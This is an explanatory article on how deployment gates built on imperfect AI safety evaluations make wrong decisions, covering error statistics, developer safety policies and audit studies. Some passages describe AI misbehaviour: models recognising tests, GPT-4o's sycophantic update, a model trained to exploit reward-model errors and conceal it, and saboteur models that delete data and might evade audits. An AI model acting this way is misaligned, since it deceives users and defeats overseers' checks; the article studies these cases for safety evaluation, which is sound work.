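# Deployment gates based on imperfect safety evaluations: wrong decisions and selection effects over time

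## What does a deployment gate decide, and how can it be wrong?

A *deployment gate* is a rule for deciding, from the results of safety evaluations, whether to release, block, keep in use, restrict or withdraw an AI system. Gates existed before AI. In the United States, a regulator must approve a new drug or type of aircraft before anyone may sell it. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls this approval regulation, in which a firm must first show by experiment that its product is safe, and proposes it for the most capable AI models. The best-known AI gates are ones that companies wrote for themselves. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a law that would let regulators block a release.

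A *candidate* is the system or version that a developer submits to the gate. Testers run an evaluation on it, for example by asking it thousands of times for help with a crime and counting how often it complies. The *pass mark* is the worst result that still allows release. If the pass mark is five harmful answers in a thousand, the developer can release a candidate that gives three but not one that gives eight.

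An *unsafe system* is one whose true risk in use exceeds the risk limit, the most risk the gate's designers want to allow, whatever its test results. Nobody can observe that risk before deployment, so the gate compares a test score with a pass mark instead. The gate is wrong when an unsafe system passes or a safe one fails.

### Release and retention

A *release decision* concerns a candidate that is not yet in use, and it rests on tests alone. A *retention decision* is whether to keep, restrict or withdraw a system already in use, and the developer can also draw on the record of what the system has done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a retention decision. The company had allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. It then saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, paused access,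 and built new evaluations from those failures. Internal use counts as deployment here, so OpenAI had passed the model at one gate and reversed that decision at a later one.

### Gates in developers' own policies

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, describe deployment gates in their safety policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of them set capability thresholds, descriptions of dangerous abilities that the developer compares with its evaluation results. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards but is not blocked outright. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before it deploys a model of "High" capability, and a model of "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development.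 According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then tells the leadership whether it thinks the model is safe enough to deploy. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the framework was on the way.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels. In the procedure described by Google DeepMind (2025), a governance body reviews a *safety case*, an argument that the safeguards reduce severe risks to an acceptable level. The model becomes generally available only if that body approves, and the review continues after deployment, so it is also a retention gate. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer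 decide based on a risk report, which must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The first version of that policy was stricter and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In the current version, the commitment to delay depends on Anthropic's position relative to competitors. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that its lead is significant.

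Some gates now come well before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review between research and internal deployment and another between internal and external deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Mathur reports that Anthropic raised the standards it must meet before training its next model and moved the start of training from November to January.

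A gate can lead to approval with conditions, such as stronger safeguards or limits on who may use the model. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time and concluded that it needed stronger safeguards (*Path to Astra*). Two months later, the company released another model with that rating, built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Limiting access changes the risk, so a model that would be unsafe if everyone could use it can be acceptable for a few users. The decision therefore depends on the model together with its safeguards and its users.

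Few of these pass marks are numbers. "Sufficiently minimised" and "acceptable" leave a lot to the judgement of the people who apply them. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. At the other extreme, *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes gates with measurable thresholds that promote a system or roll it back inside the software pipeline. A committee that passes some unsafe systems and blocks some safe ones has error rates, just as a numerical threshold does. The same arithmetic applies to both, though the committee's error rates are much harder to measure.

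### The four outcomes

The simplest gate either releases a system or blocks it. Since the system may be safe or unsafe, there are four possible outcomes, and two of them are errors. A *false clearance* is the release of an unsafe system, and a *false block* is the blocking of a safe one. False clearances can be discovered when the released system causes harm, but false blocks usually go undetected because nobody uses the blocked system and sees that it is harmless.

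An evaluation's *detection rate* is the share of unsafe systems that fail it, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of safe systems that fail it. The *base rate* is the share of candidates entering the evaluation that are unsafe, so it does not depend on the evaluation itself.

Suppose that developers submit 1,000 candidate systems, of which 200 are unsafe, and that the evaluation fails 80% of the unsafe systems and 10% of the safe ones. These round figures simplify the arithmetic. They are not estimates of the error rates of real safety evaluations, which are much less clear-cut.

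| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 720 | 80 (false blocks) | 800 |
| Unsafe | 40 (false clearances) | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Of the 760 candidates that pass, 40 (5.3%) are unsafe. Of the 240 that the gate blocks, 80 (33%) are safe. Both percentages differ from the test's own error rates. A candidate that fails is unsafe with probability 67%, even though the test detects 80% of unsafe candidates, because 80 of the 800 safe candidates also fail.

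### Bayes' rule

The general method for getting from the test's rates to these probabilities is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4 that a candidate is unsafe. The *likelihood ratio* of a test result is the probability of that result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

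odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The rule comes from counting. The number of unsafe systems that get a given result is the number of unsafe systems times the share of them that get that result, and the same holds for safe systems. Dividing one count by the other gives the equation.

For a fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.10 = 8. Odds of 1 to 4 become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. That is a probability of two thirds, which matches the 160 unsafe and 80 safe systems in the table. For a pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. Odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 18, a probability of 1/19, or 5.3% as before. A fail is stronger evidence than a pass in this example because it multiplies the odds that a system is unsafe by 8, while a pass divides them by only 4.5.

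### The same test at a different base rate

If only 20 of the 1,000 candidates are unsafe and the evaluation is unchanged, 16 of the unsafe systems fail and 4 pass. Of the 980 safe systems, 98 fail and 882 pass. The table shows this case, the original one, and a third in which half the candidates are unsafe.

| Unsafe candidates per 1,000 | Number that pass | Unsafe share of those | Number blocked | Safe share of those |
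|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 550 | 18% | 450 | 11% |
| 200 | 760 | 5.3% | 240 | 33% |
| 20 | 886 | 0.45% | 114 | 86% |

The test is the same in every row, but the meaning of its results depends on how many candidates are unsafe. When half are unsafe, a candidate that passes still has an 18% chance of being unsafe, and a fail is nearly conclusive. When only 2% are unsafe, a candidate that passes has less than a half-percent chance of being unsafe, and a fail is usually wrong. A developer who publishes a detection rate and a false alarm rate therefore also needs to estimate the share of unsafe candidates before anyone can judge how far to trust a release.

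The number of safe systems blocked for each unsafe one stopped also changes. With 200 unsafe candidates, the gate blocks one safe system for every two unsafe ones it stops. With 20, it blocks about six safe systems for each unsafe one. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the *loss ratio*, the loss from a false clearance divided by the loss from a false block. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is worthwhile. With 20 unsafe candidates, the gate makes the right decision 89.8% of the time, while releasing everything without evaluation would be right 98% of the time.

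The base rate therefore matters a great deal, but nobody knows it for frontier models. If the gate's error rates were reliably known, one could estimate the base rate from the share of candidates that fail. In the original example 24% fail, so the base rate is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. But this method requires many comparable candidates, and there are too few new frontier models, so developers have to argue for a base rate instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, harmful goals that show up across most situations) unlikely in its current ones. This base-rate argument is separate from the report's claim based on the results of the alignment assessment. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which would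 make the record of earlier models a poor guide to the next one.

### Three sources of error

An evaluation can be wrong because it has too few trials. A system that misbehaves once in 1,000 conversations will show no misbehavior in 100 test conversations about 90% of the time.

An evaluation can also measure the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* recounts how the control laboratory of an American drug company cleared a liquid medicine in 1937 after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died before inspectors had recovered the remaining stock. The failures that OpenAI saw in its long-running model look like a milder case, since the existing evaluations did not catch what the model did over long tasks. Weak testing technique has a similar effect, because it measures a weaker system than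 the one users may get. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its capability evaluations had left out basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

Finally, an AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and behave more safely during it than after deployment. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep meeting its own recommended standard on misaligned systems, partly because AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing".

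Repeating an evaluation helps only when the problem is too few trials. It doesn't help when the test can't detect the danger, and a model that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again. An unsafe system that passes every run of the same evaluation is a *persistent miss*.

### "Safe" as a cut on a continuous scale

This arithmetic sorts systems into safe and unsafe, but real risk comes in degrees. Suppose the limit is one serious incident per million uses. A system that causes 0.9 incidents per million is then safe and one that causes 1.1 is unsafe, although they are almost the same and no affordable test will tell them apart. A system that causes 100 per million is also unsafe, and the table counts it the same as the one at 1.1. People also choose the limit and sometimes change it. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and a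 change like that can move a model into a different class even though the model is the same.

The detection rate is therefore an average over very different systems. Suppose that 100 of the 200 unsafe candidates are slightly over the limit and 100 are far over it. If the evaluation detects 65% of the marginal systems and 95% of the dangerous ones, 35 marginal and 5 dangerous systems pass. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at recognising tests, the rates could be reversed, and then 5 marginal and 35 dangerous systems would pass. In both cases the detection rate is 80%, 40 unsafe systems are cleared, and 5.3% of the systems that pass are unsafe, so nobody could use these figures to tell which case had occurred.

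## How much evidence of safety does a clean test result carry?

A clean result is a run of tests in which the system does nothing harmful. The more often an unsafe system would produce the same result by luck, the weaker the result is as evidence of safety.

### The chance of a clean result

Let p be a system's *harm rate*, the probability that a single trial, such as one prompt and its response, ends in a harmful output. The probability that the trial is harmless is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the probability that n trials in a row are all harmless is

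(1 − p)^n

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this formula to public safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts. A system that does harm on 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of a clean result on a test of that size. It takes 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100. But 299 prompts are enough if the system does harm on 1 prompt in 100, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

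The same formula gives an upper limit on the harm rate after a clean result. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n clean trials the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For 520 clean prompts the limit is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. A developer who wanted a limit of one in a million would need about three million clean trials.

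A system with a harm rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result. The limit is not an estimate of the harm rate, which could be far lower, and the drug safety review warns that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is. Nor does the limit mean that the harm rate has a 95% chance of being below it, because that probability depends on what one believed before the test.

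### How far a clean result moves the odds

To use Bayes' rule, we need to know how likely a clean result is for a safe system as well. Suppose that unsafe systems have harm rate p_u and safe ones have a lower rate p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

In one of Kaur's examples, the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000 and the safe rate is half that. With 520 prompts the ratio is 0.77, which is close to 1, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety. If 20% of candidates are unsafe, a clean result lowers the probability that a candidate is unsafe only to 16%. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, where the ratio is 0.22, a pass lowers it to 5.3%.

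A developer can also choose a target ratio first and work out how many prompts it requires. Call the target τ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

which for small harm rates is approximately −ln τ / (p_u − p_s). So the number of prompts depends on the difference between the two rates. Reaching a ratio of 0.22 in Kaur's example would take about 3,000 prompts instead of 520. How small τ should be depends on the base rate and the loss ratio.

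The table gives Kaur's figures for four harm rates. In the last column, the safe system's harm rate is again half the unsafe system's.

| Harm rate of the unsafe system | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% | Prompts needed for a clean result to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
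| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than this. Kaur calculated each suite's *power*, the probability that it would detect a real difference, for a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 15% for the smallest suite to 59% for the largest, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Kaur assumed these harm rates, based on published estimates, and applied them to every suite, so the power figures reflect the number of prompts in a suite and not their quality. The power would change if a model's real harm rate differed from the assumed one.

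### Harms too rare for a benchmark

We can also solve the sample-size formula for the harm rate. Suppose developers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, the safe rate is half the unsafe rate, and a clean result should at least halve the odds that the system is unsafe. Then the unsafe rate must be at least 1.4 in 100,000, or about 1 in 72,000. For any rarer harm, even a clean result on all 100,000 trials falls short of that modest target.

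The budget of 100,000 trials is a judgement about cost, and a bigger budget would lower the limit in proportion. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate of any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the limit, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. But rare harms matter at scale, since a model that does harm once in a million requests will do so about 1,000 times in a billion. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends basing the safety claim on other evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

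Evaluators can get around the limit by estimating the probability of harmful outputs instead of counting them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each query's probability of producing the harmful behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. To estimate the probability for a single prompt, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes combining standard rare-event statistics with techniques for steering the model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of responses that consume extreme amounts of computing resources.

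Kaur's limit doesn't apply to these methods because it assumes independent trials scored only as harmful or harmless. But the methods need their own assumptions. The forecasts are reliable only if the trend continues beyond the tested range, and the probabilities that Eshra and colleagues calculate apply to the prompts their method generates, which may differ from the prompts users send.

### One failure compared with none

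It might seem obvious that one observed failure tells us more than a clean result. For rare harms it does. The probability of exactly one harmful output in n trials is n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), so the likelihood ratio is

(p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

With 520 prompts and failure rates of 1 in 1,000 for an unsafe system and 1 in 2,000 for a safe one, a single failure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 2 × 0.77, or 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.3. As both rates fall in the same proportion, the effect of a clean result approaches zero, but one failure still comes close to doubling the odds.

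If harm is ten times as common, with rates of 1 in 100 for an unsafe system and 1 in 200 for a safe one, a clean result divides the odds that the system is unsafe by about 14. A single failure still divides them by about 7, because an unsafe system would average 5.2 failures in 520 prompts and a safe one 2.6, so one failure is fewer than either would usually have. For 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure shift the odds by the same factor in opposite directions when the unsafe rate is about 1 in 750. With more prompts, this happens at a lower rate.

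Reproducing a harmful output proves that the model can produce it, but no number of clean trials can prove that it can't. Kaur treats whether a model can cause a harm as a separate question from how often the harm occurs, and warns against comparing the two likelihood ratios.

### What a red-team result is worth

Red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, often report an *attack success rate*, the share of their attempts that produced a harmful response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because the comparisons are between unlike things or the measurements aren't valid.

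Interpreting an attack success rate, even a well-measured one, also requires knowing how often the same attacks would succeed against a safe system. If any successful attack counts as a fail, a red-team campaign has a detection rate and a false alarm rate, like any other evaluation. If those rates are 0.9 and 0.1, a campaign that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If 20% of candidates are unsafe, that result lowers the probability that this one is unsafe from 20% to 2.7%. A benchmark on which unsafe systems fail 1 in 1,000 prompts and safe systems fail 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence.

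Now suppose the rates are 0.9 and 0.85. The campaign is just as successful against unsafe systems, but when it finds nothing the ratio is 0.10/0.15, or two thirds, and the 20% falls only to 14%. Five campaigns like this that all find nothing give a ratio of 0.13, which is still weaker evidence than one clean result from the first kind of campaign. If the two rates were equal, a clean result would carry no information. The rates could easily be equal if the red team counts any objectionable sentence as a success and is patient enough to get one out of almost any model.

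Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and real ones are hard to get. To measure the detection rate, a red team needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them. The false alarm rate is even harder to measure because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and the control model doesn't, the measured detection rate will be too high for the model under test.

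Trials are also easy to miscount. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. The messages depend on each other, so a hundred harmless replies don't justify the 3% limit that the rule of three would give for a hundred independent trials. A second trial requires someone else to start again without knowing what the first tester tried.

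Two such campaigns, each with a ratio of 1/9, would give a combined ratio of 1/81. But multiplying the ratios assumes that every unsafe system has the same 90% chance of failing each time. If instead the same one in ten unsafe systems passes every campaign of this type, the second campaign adds no reassurance.

### Correcting for related prompts

Benchmark authors often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. The *design effect* measures how much information this costs:

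design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect, so it equals the number of prompts when ρ is 0 and the number of families when ρ is 1.

Suppose the 520 prompts form 20 families of 26, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family. The design effect is 1 + 25 × 0.1 = 3.5, so the test provides about as much information as 149 independent prompts. The upper limit after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 2%, and a system that does harm once in 1,000 prompts gets a clean result 86% of the time instead of 59%. These figures are approximate. When the correlation is large, Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly.

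Correlations in practice can be larger than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258. That gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large on real evaluations, equivalent to having a ninth as many questions. That adjustment can also be unreliable. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model of the question families produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should across different sample sizes.

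Kaur found that the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model in 2023 counted prompts instead of responses. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts, 1,640 in all, and four of the prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. The data give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can lead to such a response, but they don't give the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users would experience.

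### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Nobody can read millions of responses, so developers often have another language model judge them. The judge makes mistakes. Suppose it raises no false alarms but catches only half of the harmful responses. A system with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 then appears to have a rate of 1 in 2,000, and its chance of a clean result on 520 prompts rises from 59% to 77%.

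*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms matter more when harm is rare. If 1 response in 1,000 is harmful and the judge flags 1% of harmless responses, it will flag about 1.1% of all responses, which is eleven times the true rate of harm.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for both kinds of mistake. People label a small set of responses, the judge labels the same set, and the comparison gives the judge's own detection rate and false alarm rate. The judge then labels a much larger set. If the highest tolerable harm rate is α, a system exactly at that limit would have this share of its responses flagged:

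false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × α

The pass mark has to be somewhat lower than this to allow for chance variation in the large set and uncertainty about the judge's two rates.

Suppose that the tolerable harm rate is 5% and that people label 1,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful. The judge flags 45 of the 50 harmful responses (90%) and 19 of the 950 harmless ones (2%). At these rates, it would flag 2% + 88% × 5% = 6.4% of responses from a system at the limit. If the judge labels 10,000 responses and the developer accepts a 5% risk of passing a system at the limit, the method lowers the pass mark from 6.4% to 5.5% to allow for sampling error. Only a system with a true harm rate below about 4% would then pass more often than not. Nearly two thirds of this allowance, measured as variance, comes from uncertainty about how often the judge flags harmless responses, so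 labelling more harmless responses by hand would help more than running the judge on a larger set.

Feng and colleagues guarantee that the risk of passing a system whose failure rate is at or above the tolerable limit stays at the chosen level. They call this a finite-sample guarantee in their abstract, but their theorem includes error terms that vanish only as the sets of labels grow, so the guarantee is approximate in practice. It also assumes that the human labels are correct, that the responses are independent draws from the same source, and that the judge's mistakes are independent. The method relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues say may be less precise when failures are rare, and rare failures matter most for a gate meant to prevent catastrophic harm. If the judge is poor, the method can be worse at recognising a safe system than a test that uses only the human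 labels.

A judge's error rates may not carry over from one model to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the gap between a judge's detection rate and its false alarm rate on biology questions. For one judge, the gap was 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. The correction for judge error divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies small errors, and one corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to adversarial attacks and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. Another judge had flagged all of the labelled responses beforehand, so the study doesn't measure how much harm judges miss in unflagged responses.

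No formula can correct the results of a judge that never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent for ordering food and drink. Its automated gate failed none of 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. The judge's notes often described these problems, but the developers had connected the gate only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In that situation, the gate would flag nothing whether the agent was good or bad.

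### Test prompts and real use

Even if a developer has dealt with all of this and knows exactly how often the system does harm on test prompts, that rate places no limit on how often it does harm in use. Suppose a system does harm on every request of one type and on no others. If that type makes up 1 in 10,000 test prompts but 1 in 10 real requests, a test of 520 prompts will find no harm 95% of the time, yet the system will do harm on a tenth of its real requests. Adding more prompts from the same mix doesn't help. With a billion, the developer would measure a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 very precisely, but the rate in use would still be 1,000 times higher.

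To relate the harm rate in use to the rate in the test, a developer must assume something about how the two mixes of requests differ. If no type of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most ten times the test rate, and the upper limit after 520 clean independent prompts becomes 5.7%. That limit depends on the assumption, which nobody can check from the test results. Developers can try to make the assumption more plausible by testing on inputs that resemble real traffic, which is the purpose of OpenAI's deployment simulation.

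Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. Most of the real requests were ordinary, though, and a benchmark of attacks should look different from ordinary requests. A fairer comparison would use real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

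## How often do real safety evaluations get it wrong?

Nobody can give a general error rate for safety evaluations. To measure an evaluation's detection rate and false alarm rate, developers would have to know which systems were unsafe, and they rarely find out, especially for the systems they block.

### Blocked systems leave no record

In the running example, the gate releases 760 of the 1,000 candidates and blocks 240. Suppose every unsafe system among the 760 causes enough trouble in use for the developers to recognise it. They then know that 40 of the released systems were unsafe and 720 were safe, but not how many of the 240 blocked systems were unsafe. If all 240 were unsafe, the evaluation caught 240 of 280 unsafe systems, a detection rate of 86%, with no false alarms. If all 240 were safe, it caught none of the 40 unsafe systems and failed 25% of the safe ones. The true detection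 rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 10% lie within these ranges, and watching the released systems for longer won't narrow them.

Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes a company that wanted to automate decisions on its small loans. When the algorithm would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, the repayment data showed which of them was right. There was no such data for loans that the officer had refused and the algorithm would have approved, because those loans were never made.

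Deployment gates have the same asymmetry. A developer who wants a stricter gate can count how many of the 40 unsafe releases the new rule would have stopped and how many of the 720 safe ones it would have blocked. A looser rule would release some of the 240 blocked systems, and nobody knows how those would have behaved. A gate can therefore stay too strict for years without any evidence building up against it. The developer can run more tests on a blocked system, but they don't provide a record of how it behaves after release.

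Lenders can partly work around the missing outcomes of applicants they refuse. D'Amour reviews a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly assigns cases to one of two ways of deciding, both in live use, and can measure which makes better decisions. The method needs many comparable cases, such as a lender's thousands of applicants, but a frontier developer has only a handful of models.

### A false clearance that came to light

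OpenAI has described one of its own false clearances in detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it much more *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that results on the standard test sets had mostly looked good, especially on those for behaviour. People also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of users. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy.

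The warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI has talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

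A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI believes this reward helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It committed to treating behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. It was also adding sycophancy tests to the release process. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early.

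One case isn't enough to conclude that the expert testers should have a veto, because it doesn't show how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If OpenAI had listened to them in April and blocked the update, nobody would have learned that they were right.

### Audits of models with a known fault

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by building a faulty model on purpose and seeing whether auditors find the fault. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such an exercise with four teams. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from its *reward model*, a second AI that imitates human judgement to score responses during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model about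 all 52, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it not to admit why it did so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits.

Three teams could examine the model and a sample of its training data. The fourth had no access to the data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers gave every team one of the odd behaviours and asked for its cause and for other behaviours with the same cause. The teams' methods included:

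- chatting with the model and cataloguing its strange answers
- asking it to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy)
- writing the opening words of its answers, to see how it would continue
- using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

The three teams with access to the training data got the right answer, and the team without it failed. The successful teams all found the few documents that described the reward model's errors, and could then read the full list there or ask the model for it. A researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic later showed that searching the training data for text similar to the prompt the researcher had used worked equally well. Real models may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with them,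 and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared.

In that exercise the auditors knew something was wrong, so it couldn't measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, also included harmless models. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent tested all five with the settings of a real pre-release audit and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher with a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

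He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for both benign models, though both had raised some red flags. Blocking only the models he rated above 50% would have led to no wrong decisions here, but a lower threshold might have blocked the benign models too.

The automated agent did worse on its own. Its summary report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained on the most blatant examples. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, but the averages hid it because all five models misbehaved in many minor ways. The auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues note that comparing the scores with those of the publicly released version of Sonnet 4.5 would have revealed the saboteurs. But the benign models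 also scored worse than that version, so a pass mark set at its level would probably have failed all five.

The saboteurs were "overt", which limits how far the result generalises. The researchers didn't train them to make their sabotage hard to detect or to evade the audit. All three sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain, though two did so in under 1% of responses on one set of ordinary coding tasks. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model that only does slightly poor work to be much harder to catch, because no single transcript would prove sabotage. They also think a model that noticed the audit might escape it.

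### How little these counts pin down

Three successes in four is a 75% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19.4% to 99.4%. If each team's true chance of success were at the lower limit, three or more of the four would succeed about 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, at least one would fail about 2.5% of the time.

| Audit | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
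| Teams that found the hidden objective | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |
| Saboteurs caught by the auditor with the agent | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Benign models wrongly flagged by the auditor | 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |
| Saboteurs caught by the agent alone | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |

Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they treat the cases as random draws from the systems that a real gate would face. The four teams all examined the same model, so their results help estimate how often teams find that one fault, but not the detection rate across different unsafe systems. The auditor's evidence against the saboteurs was stronger than the count suggests, because he had transcripts of clear sabotage, but it came from only three models built by one group. To show with 95% confidence that an audit's detection rate is above 80%, auditors would need to catch 14 different unsafe models without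 missing one.

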